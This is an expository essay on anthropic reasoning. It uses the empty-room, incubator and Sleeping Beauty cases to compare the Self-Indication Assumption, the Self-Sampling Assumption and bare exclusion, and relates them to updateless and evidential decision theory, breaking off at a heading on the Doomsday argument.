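# Updating on One's Own Existence: Anthropic Reasoning and Updateless Decision Theory

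## What does it mean to update on your own existence?

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what observers can conclude from the fact that they exist, and from where and when they find themselves. Some of its conclusions are trivial, such as that observers who arise on a planet will find that it can support life. Others are much less clear. As Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, anyone alive can be certain that they had parents, but it is harder to say what probability they should give to having siblings.

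The standard approach treats your existence as evidence. You begin with several worlds that might be real, notice that you exist, and discard the worlds in which you don't. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, discards none of these worlds. It looks for the plan that does best on average over all the worlds it first thought possible, including those in which it never exists.

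### The empty room

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin next to a sealed room. If the coin lands heads, the room stays empty. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person in the room and tells that person how the arrangement works. You find yourself in the room. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails?

Probability theory handles this in three steps. You start with a prior, which is the probability you give to each possible world before you take a given piece of evidence into account. The coin is fair, so the prior is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Then you need a likelihood for each world: the probability of the evidence on the supposition that this world is the real one. The evidence here is that you exist in the room. Its likelihood is 1 given tails and 0 given heads, because the heads world has nobody in it to be you. Finally you condition on the evidence. You multiply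 each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

P(tails | I exist) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Your confidence in tails goes from 1/2 to 1. This is a pure existence update, since your only evidence is that you exist.

Conditioning doesn't always end in certainty. If the machine were faulty and also created a person after one in ten heads tosses, the probability of your existing given heads would be 1/10. Your existence would then be strong evidence for tails, raising its probability from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/20), or 10/11.

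A person in the corridor who was told that the room had an occupant would also move from 1/2 to 1. Armstrong holds that when a world contains no exact duplicates of you, updating on your existence generally gives the same result that an outside observer would reach on hearing of it. But the person in the corridor could have been told that the room was empty, whereas you could never have discovered that you did not exist.

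The prior is also odd, because you never believed that tails had a probability of 1/2. You did not exist before the toss. The prior describes the situation from the outside. Armstrong calls such probabilities "non-anthropic", and explains them as the judgement of an outsider who exists in none of the worlds, or who ignores their own existence. Judgements made from that standpoint, before any observation, are called ex ante. The rest of the discussion depends on how much weight the ex ante standpoint should keep once you know you are in the room.

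### Which world, and where in it

Suppose the machine instead always creates somebody. Heads produces one person in one room, and tails produces two people in separate, identical rooms. This is the incubator, a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. Bostrom has one man on tails and two on heads, but this report uses Armstrong's labels. If you wake in the dark in one of the rooms, knowing the set-up, what probability should you give to heads?

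The calculation used for the empty room doesn't help here, because both worlds contain somebody in your situation and you can't rule either out. You might conclude that you have learned nothing about the coin, which is fair, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Or you might think that a world with two people in it had twice as many chances for you to be one of them, which lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. Of the two best-known rules for such cases, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) gives 1/2 and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives 1/3.

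Bostrom adds a second stage, in which the lights come on. The lone man in the one-person world has a black beard. In the two-person world, one man has a black beard and the other a white one. Seeing a white beard in the mirror would prove that there are two people, so seeing a black one must be some evidence against there being two. It halves the odds on the two-person world, because a man in that world has only an even chance of having the black beard. This holds whatever probability you gave to heads in the dark.

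You learned from the mirror that you are the person with the black beard, and this is evidence about which world is real. The fact that somebody has a black beard isn't evidence either way, because it is true in both worlds.

Philosophers call a belief of this kind self-locating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket looking for the shopper with the torn sack, then realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". In a more extreme example from David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna while the other lives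 on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is.

A possible world is like a complete map, and a position is like that map with an arrow marking a particular individual at a particular time. Philosophers call a world with an individual and a time picked out a centred world. The incubator case has two possible worlds but three possible positions, since you might be alone or in either of the two rooms that exist on tails.

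Positions can differ only in time, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to wide attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem asks what probability she should then give to heads.

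Again there are two worlds and three positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. One answer is 1/2, because Beauty gave heads that probability on Sunday and already knew that she would wake. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3, although he counts something as new information only if it rules out a possible world, and Beauty's waking rules out none. He therefore accepts the strange consequence that a perfectly rational person can be sure on Sunday that her probability for heads will have changed by Monday, even though she will have learned nothing new and her mind will have worked properly throughout. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, describes opinion as split between the two camps and argues that both are wrong.

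| Case | Heads | Tails | Worlds that finding yourself there rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | nobody | one person | heads |
| Incubator | one person | two people | none |
| Sleeping Beauty | one waking | two wakings | none |

Unlike the people in the incubator, Beauty existed on Sunday, before the experiment, when she held the prior as a real opinion and could have made plans based on it. This difference will matter later.

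Conditioning also has trouble with self-locating beliefs. Once conditioning has made you certain of something, it can never make you less certain of it. That is reasonable for facts that stay fixed, such as the atomic number of lead. But a professor who is certain at 11.30 that it isn't noon yet will have to give up that belief half an hour later, and conditioning gives her no way to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is general agreement that the rule must be amended or supplemented to handle beliefs like hers, and there are several competing proposals for what to add. This problem doesn't arise in the empty room, since "I exist" never becomes false while you are there to think it.

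### From beliefs to choices

Even if Beauty settles on a probability for heads, she still may not know what to do. If somebody offers her a bet at each waking, she can be fairly sure that she will decide the same way on both days after tails, because the two wakings are alike in every respect she could reason from. Armstrong observes that neither SSA nor SIA settles whether she may take this into account. That is a question for decision theory, and the two leading theories imply different answers.

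Under both evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. You can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right nine times in ten has already guessed your choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the guess was that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, an act's value depends on what you should expect to be true given that you do it. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1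 × $1,001,000, or $101,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only the opaque box. Under CDT, an act's value depends on what it would cause. Your choice can't change the prediction, so the probability that the million is there is the same whichever act you choose, and a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because doing so is worth exactly $1,000 more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the same conflict arises without a predictor when two isolated people who think exactly alike each make a choice. Each one's choice is evidence of the other's but has no effect on it. The two people whom the incubator creates on tails are in this position, and so are Beauty's two wakings, except that her Monday self might also affect her Tuesday self.

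Newcomb's problem also shows the difference between judging acts and judging policies. An act is what you do in the situation you are in, and a policy assigns an act to every situation you might find yourself in. Defenders of CDT can agree that it would be wise to turn yourself into the kind of person who takes one box, if you had the chance before the predictor made its guess, since the predictor would then leave you the million. They can still maintain that once the boxes are in front of you, taking both is the rational act, even though the best disposition to have would lead you to take only one.

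Some people see this as a reason to evaluate policies. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*, both CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time because their followers would sometimes see the value of agreeing to something beforehand, but refuse it when the moment comes. Dai's proposal describes choice differently. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, spells out a version in which the algorithm compares every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before using any input, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. When an input arrives, the algorithm returns the output that mapping prescribes.

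### Two procedures

An agent can then get from its prior to an act in two ways. It can update first, discarding the worlds in which nobody has its observations and rescaling the probabilities of the rest (and perhaps adjusting them for the number of observers, as SIA would require). It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the remaining worlds. Or it can keep every world at its prior probability, including worlds in which it doesn't exist, find the policy with the highest expected utility over all of them, and take the act that policy assigns to its present situation.

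An agent that chooses the second way can still have a view about where it is. Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates how to form beliefs from which expected utility to maximise. You could be certain, in the formerly empty room, that the coin landed tails, and still act on the policy that looked best ex ante. DiGiovanni adds that if an agent always chooses this way, how it updates its beliefs makes no difference to what it does. The dispute between the two procedures is therefore about how an agent should use the fact of its own existence when it chooses, and an agent could settle that without settling what to believe in the incubator.

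Both procedures can be applied to a bet in the empty room example. Somebody pushes a betting slip under the door that costs $1 and pays $3 if the coin landed tails. If you update first, you rule out heads, so the slip is certain to bring a profit of $2 and you buy it. If you choose by policy, you compare buying the slip whenever you find yourself in the room with never buying it. The buying policy earns $2 if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, because then nobody is there to receive the slip. Each outcome has probability 1/2, so buying is worth $1 ex ante. Never buying is worth $0, so you buy the slip.

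The two procedures put different values on the slip and lead to the same purchase. When do they lead to different acts?

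## Can your own existence be evidence for anything?

You can update on your own existence only if "I exist" counts as evidence, and some philosophers deny that it does. They point out that you could never have observed your own non-existence, and that you already knew you existed before anybody mentioned the coin. If either objection succeeds, it is a mistake to update on your existence at all.

### Observations you were bound to make

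The physicist Brandon Carter argued along these lines in 1983 about the origin of life. It is tempting to treat life on Earth as a sign that life starts easily on planets like ours. But anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where life did start, whether that happens often or hardly ever. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, puts the argument in terms of Bayes' theorem. Carter gives life on Earth a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses, so the likelihoods drop out of the calculation:

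P(easy | life on Earth) = P(easy) / (P(easy) + P(hard)) = P(easy)

The probability that life starts easily is then the same after the evidence as before it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects in the same way to the fine-tuning argument for God, which starts from the claim that life could not exist if the constants of physics were slightly different. According to *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence* (Monton 2006), Sober insists that we include our own existence in our background knowledge. Given that we exist, the constants must permit life whether somebody designed the universe or it arose by chance, so the fact that they permit life favours neither hypothesis.

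Selection effects of this kind do occur. Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* discusses Arthur Eddington's standard example, in which a fisherman uses a net that can't hold small fish. If everything in the net is long, he has learned nothing about whether the lake also contains small fish, because he would have caught only long ones either way. But if he wasn't sure the lake had any long fish, he can infer from his catch that it does, because otherwise the net would have been empty.

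The empty room is like the second case. The likelihood of your being there given heads is 0. You could get a likelihood of 1 only by supposing both that the coin landed heads and that you are in the room, but the set-up rules out that combination.

Whitmire borrows some plainer examples from Juhl's *Fine-tuning and old evidence* (2007). Our existence is evidence against the hypotheses that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago and that a pandemic wiped out humanity a thousand years ago. If our existence had a likelihood of 1 on every hypothesis, it would give us no reason to reject either of these.

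The best-known reply to Carter and Sober is the firing squad, which the philosopher John Leslie used as an analogy for fine-tuning. In Richard Swinburne's version, which Joel Pust quotes in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* (2007), twelve expert marksmen fire twelve rounds each at a prisoner and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner says his survival needs no explanation, since he wouldn't be there to notice if they had hit him. Swinburne calls the remark absurd. If the prisoner had thought there was one chance in a thousand that somebody had bribed the marksmen to miss, and one in a billion that honest marksmen would all miss by accident, he should now think bribery about a million times more likely than accident.

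Monton reports that Sober accepts this conclusion about the prisoner but rejects the analogy, because we know a good deal about how marksmen behave and have no comparable data on how universes come about. That may be a fair objection to fine-tuning arguments, but it differs from Sober's original one. If the prisoner can learn from his survival, then a fact can be good evidence even though you wouldn't be around to observe its opposite. Jonathan Weisberg also used the firing squad against Sober, and traced the disagreement to what an agent should treat as background information when calculating likelihoods. The objection about missing data doesn't apply to the empty room, where you know that the coin is fair and how the machine works.

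### Evidence you already had

Carter's likelihoods are wrong for the empty room, but there is also a problem with evidence in general, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and which is called the problem of old evidence. If you are already certain of a fact E, then P(E) = 1, and conditioning on E changes nothing, so P(H | E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H. No fact you already know could then support a new theory. Yet astronomers had measured the slow shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, and physicists still count that shift as important support for the theory.

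The usual remedy is to set the fact aside, either historically, by going back to your opinions before you learned it, or counterfactually, by asking what your opinions would be if you had never learned it. Monton uses the counterfactual method and calls the resulting probabilities "ur-probabilities". If you set aside all your evidence this way, you get an ur-prior, a hypothetical credence held before any evidence. Christopher Meacham has examined the rule that your credence in a hypothesis at any time should equal its ur-prior conditional on everything you know at that time. Under this rule, the order in which you learn things makes no difference, so if you woke in the room and heard about the coin only an hour later, you would still end up certain of tails.

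Monton has an example very close to this. God tells you that a box contains either a black ball or a white one, and you give each a probability of 0.5. God then explains that he drew a random number from 1 to 20 before deciding what to create:

| Number drawn | Universe | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | no life possible | black |
| 10 | no life possible | white |
| 11 to 19 | life possible | white |
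| 20 | life possible | black |

Since you are alive, the number was between 11 and 20, and nine of those ten numbers go with a white ball, so your probability for white should rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Monton argues that you need both God's explanation and the fact that you are alive to make this update, in reply to the objection that the explanation was your only evidence. Someone who heard the explanation without knowing that the universe permits life would stay at 0.5, and so would someone who knew this but hadn't heard the explanation.

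Whitmire applies the same reasoning to your birth. Suppose you think it equally likely that your parents did or didn't use contraception, and that the yearly chance of conception was 0.01 with it and 0.85 without. Using the likelihoods from before you were conceived, Whitmire calculates a probability of 0.99 that your parents weren't using contraception. It would be strange to argue instead that you have learned nothing because you exist either way.

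Monton admits that it isn't always clear what an ur-prior should be, and says that the difficulty is worst when you have to imagine being unsure that you exist. To forget that the universe permits life, you might keep the laws of physics and forget the values of the constants, or keep the list of particles and forget the laws. Monton finds that the fine-tuning argument works on the first choice and fails on the second, and sees no rational grounds for choosing between them. The coin example avoids this problem because the machine's design fixes the probabilities.

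In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) rejects the rule of matching credence to total evidence. In one case, you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat and switch it on on Friday. You and the duplicate now have the same experiences and apparent memories. If your evidence favours neither position, under the rule you should be only 50% confident that you are the original. Schwarz thinks you should stay as confident as you were on Monday, because everything that happened during the week was what you expected. But his objection only works if you have earlier beliefs to preserve. Beauty has some from Sunday, but a person the machine has just created in the room has none.

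### Pust's objection and Horgan's answer

Pust thinks the remedy works for Mercury and fails for your own existence. He starts from a standard definition, on which E is evidence for H, given background knowledge K, if and only if

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K).

He takes these probabilities to be degrees of belief that a rational person could have in some possible state of knowledge. You can easily imagine not knowing about Mercury's orbit. But there is no state of knowledge in which you could rationally doubt that you exist, so "I exist" has a probability of 1 in all of them. It is always part of K already, and the two sides of the inequality are always equal. (Benja Fallenstein's "l-zombies", possible minds that are never physically real, are meant to make even this certainty look less secure.)

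Pust supports the premise with a bet. A woman who was only 90% sure that she existed would regard ten cents as a fair price for a ticket paying a dollar if she didn't exist. She could never collect, so a bookmaker who knew only that she existed would be sure of keeping her money.

A defender of ur-priors can reply that they measure how strongly one proposition supports another and aren't meant to be anybody's opinions. Pust answers with a dilemma. If ur-priors are degrees of belief that you could rationally have, they must give "I exist" a probability of 1. If they aren't, they no longer fit the ordinary idea of evidence. Evidence in the ordinary sense makes it rational to be more confident than you would have been without it, and you would have had no beliefs at all if you didn't exist.

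Pust does not think the firing squad refutes him either. The prisoner existed before the shots and could reasonably doubt that he would survive them. He also learns that no bullet hit him. At most, the case shows that *continued* existence can be evidence, and the person in the empty room has no earlier existence.

Pust and Terence Horgan have argued over the same point in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, defends 1/3 as the probability of heads. He has Beauty first set aside the fact that she is awake and assign a preliminary probability of 1/4 to each combination of coin result (heads or tails) and day (Monday or Tuesday). She then takes into account that she is awake, which rules out Tuesday after heads and leaves three equally likely possibilities, only one of which has heads.

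Pust objects that Tuesday after heads should have had a probability of zero from the start, because Beauty would be asleep then and could never believe that she was in it. Horgan replies that, relative to the limited information Beauty is using, Tuesday after heads has a degree of support of 1/4 whether or not anyone could occupy it and think about it. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, turn the procedure into a general rule that lets an agent set aside old information and then condition on it, all at a single moment. After Pust criticised that version too, Horgan maintained that the objections did not undermine it.

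Horgan is in effect accepting the second half of Pust's dilemma, which doesn't seem very hard to accept. People often give probabilities to situations in which they would have no beliefs. Anyone who buys life insurance, for example, has thought about the chance of being dead within the year. Pust could answer that the buyer is alive when she forms this opinion. That is true, but it only requires that someone hold the belief, and that person doesn't have to be in the situation she is assessing. In the case of the empty room, someone in the corridor can assign the probability.

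### Three things you might learn in the room

Whether the person in the corridor can really stand in for you depends on what the evidence is. Three propositions are easy to run together here: that someone exists, that someone with your experiences exists, and that you exist. Suppose that a caretaker is always in the corridor, whichever way the coin lands. Suppose also that in the incubator, where heads produces one person and tails produces two, everybody wakes to the same experiences in the dark. The propositions then have these likelihoods:

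| Proposition | Empty room, heads | Empty room, tails | Incubator, heads | Incubator, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone exists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone with my experiences exists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| I exist | 0 | more than 0 | disputed | disputed |

"Someone exists" is not evidence against heads in the empty room, because the caretaker makes it true on heads as well. "Someone with my experiences exists" rules out heads by itself. So does "I exist", even if the machine could have made any of a million people and had only a one-in-a-million chance of making you, because on heads you had no chance of existing. Similarly, in the contraception case, a couple who conceive are very unlikely to conceive you in particular, but this doesn't affect the comparison if it is equally unlikely with and without contraception.

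Pust's objection applies to the first and third propositions. You couldn't rationally doubt that you exist, and since your existence entails that a conscious being exists, you couldn't doubt that either. But you could have had different experiences, and there are many states of knowledge in which you aren't aware of waking in a sealed room and hearing about a machine. The caretaker, who knows the set-up, can assign a probability of 1/2 to someone inside having such experiences, and can find out by opening the door. A rational person could therefore hold the ur-prior that the second proposition requires, so Pust's objection doesn't apply to that proposition.

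You can also be certain of tails without treating your existence as evidence. Suppose you wake in the room knowing nothing about the coin, and are then told how the machine works. Everyone would count this as new information, and combined with your knowledge that you are in the room, it rules out heads. Pust can agree, treating the set-up as the evidence and your existence as background. Juhl's asteroid and pandemic hypotheses work the same way. They refute Carter's claim about likelihoods, but Pust can reject both as inconsistent with what we already know about ourselves.

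His objection has more force in the incubator, where someone has your experiences whichever way the coin lands. If your existence favours tails there, it must be because *you* are more likely to exist in a world with two people than in a world with one. According to the Doomsday argument, your place in the order of human births is evidence that there will not be many more people. Some critics reply, on similar grounds, that your existing at all is evidence that there will be a great many people, and that the two effects cancel. Pust rejects this reply because it requires a starting probability below 1 for your existence, which nobody could rationally have.

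You can't avoid the issue by choosing the weaker proposition, because philosophers generally agree that you should use all your evidence, and the choice between a weaker and a stronger description can change the result. *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (Draper, Draper and Pust, 2007) defends an objection of this kind, due to Roger White, to the claim that fine-tuning supports the existence of many universes. As *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (Schell, 2014) explains the objection, having many universes makes it more likely that some universe permits life, but no more likely that ours does. Likewise, in the incubator you know that someone has your experiences and also that you are that someone. It remains to be decided whether the second fact bears on the coin.

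### Can your position tell you which world is real?

On one view, learning only where or when you are, or which person you are, should never change your beliefs about which world is actual. Michael Titelbaum, who argues against this view, named it the relevance-limiting thesis. If it is right, you should rule out the worlds in which nobody has your observations and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. This update, bare exclusion, makes you certain of tails in the empty room. It leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 in the dark incubator, where there are no worlds to rule out.

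Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, defends a related view. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about your position. The first, which she calls superficially self-locating, is the kind you have when you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is. Each answer belongs to a different possible world, because in any one world you wake at only one time that morning. Biological processes determine when you wake, and your probabilities should reflect what you know about them. The second is pure self-locating uncertainty. If somebody makes a perfect duplicate of Dr Evil and tells Dr Evil about it, he no longer knows whether he is the original or the copy, but both exist in the same world. No physical process put him in one body rather than the other, so there is nothing for his probabilities to reflect.

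A small change can turn uncertainty about which person you are into uncertainty about the world. Suppose someone makes two copies of a woman, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before they see their hair, each copy is uncertain only about which one she is. But if one of the dyes stings and neither copy knows which, then whether the copy with sore eyes has blue or green hair is an ordinary question about the world.

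Adlam argues that rationality places no constraint on pure self-locating probabilities beyond consistency. She concludes that there may be a right way to distribute your confidence over whole worlds, but that you can then divide each world's share among the positions in it as you like. This claim is about how you assign probabilities, but it fits well with the relevance-limiting thesis, which is about what you do when you learn your position, because a division you could make however you liked is a poor basis for changing your mind about the world. In a footnote, Adlam suggests that her view supports the "double halfers" about Sleeping Beauty, who give heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes and still 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday.

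Neither view rules out the update in the empty room, because you have only one possible position there and the caretaker could learn everything relevant about the coin by looking through the door. The relevance-limiting thesis does have an awkward consequence in the incubator when the lights come on. Seeing a white beard in the mirror proves tails, since only the tails world has a man with one. But if you see a black beard, you learn only which man you are, since both worlds contain a man who sees one, so by the thesis your probability for heads should stay at 1/2.

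Suppose that in the dark you split your confidence in tails evenly between its two positions. You then have a 1/4 chance of seeing a white beard and a 3/4 chance of seeing a black one. Your probability for heads will be 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, which averages 3/8, but your probability now is 1/2. You know in advance that looking in the mirror can lower your confidence in heads but never raise it. This holds for any split that gives the white beard some chance. Ordinarily, that would be a reason to lower your confidence before you look.

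A defender of the thesis has to say that this ordinary principle fails for self-locating beliefs. That is a drawback, but Elga accepts a similar one in the opposing view when he allows Beauty to be sure on Sunday that her probability for heads will be lower on Monday.

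## How strongly does existing favour worlds with more observers?

Every rule for updating on your existence gives the same answer in the empty-room example, because one of the two worlds has nobody in it. When several worlds contain people and some contain more than others, the rules differ on how likely you were to exist in each world.

In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni shows where this question comes from. Take a possible world w, and let o be what you currently observe. Write N(w) for the number of observers in w, and n(w) for the number of them who observe o. To observe o in w, you would have to exist in w and also be one of the observers there who see o. If you were equally likely to be any observer in w, then

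P(I observe o | w) = P(I exist | w) × n(w) / N(w)

The fraction on the right only requires counting. The factor before it is harder to determine, because even a complete description of w doesn't identify which inhabitant is you. DiGiovanni finds two natural ways to determine it.

One view is that you were bound to exist in any world with observers. Then P(I exist | w) is 1 for every inhabited world, and the likelihood of your evidence is n(w) / N(w). This is SSA with all observers as the reference class. Another view, SIA, is that your chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, so P(I exist | w) is c × N(w) for some small constant c. Multiplying this by n(w) / N(w) gives a likelihood of c × n(w). Since c is the same for every world, it cancels when you normalise the probabilities, so only n(w) affects how you update.

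SIA's answer is easiest to accept when there is a real pool of candidates. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, imagines that researchers have recruited you for an experiment without telling you how many subjects it has. If they drew n people from a pool of M, your chance of being among them was n/M, so being picked favours a large n. SIA treats existing like being recruited, although it is far from clear what the pool would be.

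Bare exclusion rejects the idea that you could have been any of the observers in w, so on this view chance played no part in which one you are. The likelihood is 1 if anybody in w observes o and 0 if nobody does. SSA gives the same result if the reference class contains only people who observe exactly what you do, since their share of that class is always 1.

| Rule | Chance that I exist in w | Weight of w once I observe o |
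|---|---|---|
| SIA | proportional to N(w) | prior × n(w) |
| SSA | 1 if w has any observers | prior × n(w) / N(w) |
| Bare exclusion | 1 if anyone in w observes o | prior if n(w) is at least 1, otherwise 0 |

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities.

The meaning of SIA has changed. Neal reports that Bostrom used the name for a step that supplements SSA. You first take your existence as evidence that your reference class is large (SIA), then reason as a random member of that class (SSA). Writers now usually use "SIA" for both steps together. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, defines it as updating in proportion to the number of observers who have your evidence, and the table follows that usage. Neal proves that the choice of reference class makes no difference once you take both steps, as long as the class includes everyone who could have observed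 what you have. Bostrom's step alone favours worlds with more people of any kind in your reference class, while under the current definition extra people count only if they share your evidence.

### Three worlds

Suppose there are three possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/3. World A has one observer, in a red room. World B has ten observers, one in a red room and nine in blue rooms. World C has no observers. You wake in the dark, knowing all this.

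Your existence eliminates C under every rule. Under SIA, A then has a weight of 1/3 × 1 and B a weight of 1/3 × 10, so their probabilities are 1/11 and 10/11. Under SSA, each gets 1/2, because the share of observers in your situation is 1 in both worlds. Bare exclusion also gives each 1/2.

Then the lights come on and your room is red. Each world has one person in a red room, so n(w) is 1 for both and SIA gives each world a probability of 1/2. Under SSA the shares are now 1 in A and 1/10 in B, which raises the probability of A to 10/11.

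| Rule | A in the dark | B in the dark | A after seeing red | B after seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| Bare exclusion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under both SIA and SSA, seeing red multiplies the odds on A by ten, because everyone in A sees red and only a tenth of the people in B do. The rules differ only in the odds you start with before seeing the colour. Under bare exclusion, seeing red leaves the odds unchanged even though seeing blue would prove B, which violates ordinary conditioning in the same way as the black beard case.

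The prior for C doesn't affect any of these numbers. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) proves that removing the worlds without observers before applying SIA doesn't change the answer. Even if C had a prior of 98%, and A and B had 1% each, you would still give B a probability of 10/11 in the dark.

Bare exclusion makes it hard to learn from experiments, even though ignoring the number of observers may look cautious. If A instead had ten observers, all in red rooms, seeing red should favour A, and both SIA and SSA would give it a probability of 10/11. Bare exclusion would leave it at 1/2, because somebody sees red in both worlds. Bostrom noticed the same difficulty in cosmology, where Neal calls it the problem of freak observers. Whichever theory is true, a large enough universe will contain someone who gets any given experimental result, if only through faulty equipment.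 If all you learned from a measurement was that someone had obtained it, no measurement could help you choose between theories of such a universe.

### The incubator and Sleeping Beauty

In the dark incubator, SIA gives heads, with its one person, a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails, with its two people, a weight of 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. SSA and bare exclusion leave it at 1/2. When the lights come on and you see that you have a black beard, there is one person like you in each world, so SIA raises the probability of heads to 1/2. SSA raises it to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3.

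Applying the rules to Sleeping Beauty means counting wakings instead of people, so Carlsmith states both rules in terms of observer-moments, which are observers at particular times. Being unsure what day it is then works like being unsure who you are. Telling Beauty that it is Monday has the same effect as the black beard.

| Rule | Heads on waking | Heads after a black beard, or on hearing that it is Monday |
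|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bare exclusion | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Elga reached 1/3 without SIA. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday evening to toss it. If she learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. This makes Monday with heads and Monday with tails equally probable. If she learns instead that the coin lands tails, she has no reason to favour either day, so Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are equally probable. All three positions must then be equally probable, and only one of them has heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

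SSA conflicts with the first step of this argument because it implies that, on Monday afternoon, Beauty would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin was about to land heads. David Lewis accepted this result, but Barlow reports that nearly everyone who has written on the problem since has found it unsatisfactory.

The double halfers avoid it by keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout, as bare exclusion does. Barlow shows that Beauty must then either be certain on waking that it is Monday or use some new definition of conditional probability. If heads has a probability of 1/2, and still has 1/2 given that it is Monday, then Monday with tails must be as probable as Monday with heads. Each has a probability of 1/2, so Tuesday has a probability of 0.

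Barlow turns Elga's first step into a general principle. Suppose somebody outside telephones the red room in the three-world case, and you answer. The caller can now rule out C and gives A and B 1/2 each. The caller tells you that you are in the red room, so you both have the same information and ought to agree. You do agree if you use SIA, but if you use SSA you give A a probability of 10/11, and neither of you can add anything that would resolve the disagreement.

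Barlow proves that, given a mild technical condition, only SIA satisfies both this principle and the principle that you are equally likely to be any of the people in your world. SSA instead satisfies a third principle, that before you learn your position, your probabilities for worlds should match those of an outsider who knows only that somebody exists. No rule can satisfy all three unless every inhabited world has the same number of observers.

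In a case that Barlow takes from Pittard, the halfer rule makes two people disagree with each other. Four people go to sleep, and the experimenters choose one of them at random to be the Waker. They wake the Waker three times, each time with a different one of the others, and everyone forgets each waking afterwards. You wake and find yourself with Beth. By symmetry, each of you seems equally likely to be the Waker, which is also SIA's answer. But under the halfer rule, you give yourself a 1/4 chance of being the Waker and Beth 3/4, because if you were the Waker, there was only a one in three chance that this waking would be with her. Beth reasons the same way and gives you 3/4. Pittard keeps the halfer view even though you and Beth could talk for as long as you like without finding any evidence that one of you has and the other lacks.

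### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other only about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA announces that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. If an experiment later seems to refute the first theory, she replies that the experimenters must have cheated or made a mistake, because the chance of that is much greater than one in a trillion.

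This is the three-world case in the dark, with larger numbers. The rule sets no limit on how far the odds can grow with the population, though ten-to-one odds on B may seem harmless. Barlow adds that, with some plausible extensions, the same reasoning leads to certainty that the universe is infinite, without anyone having to observe it.

Under the current definition of SIA, extra observers matter only if you might be one of them, which Neal's description in terms of species leaves out. Suppose Earth is at the centre of a finite universe, and two theories differ only in how many people live farther out. If those people can all tell that they aren't at the centre, both theories have the same number of observers with your evidence, and SIA favours neither. SSA strongly favours the theory with fewer people, because you make up a larger share of its population.

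### The Doomsday argument

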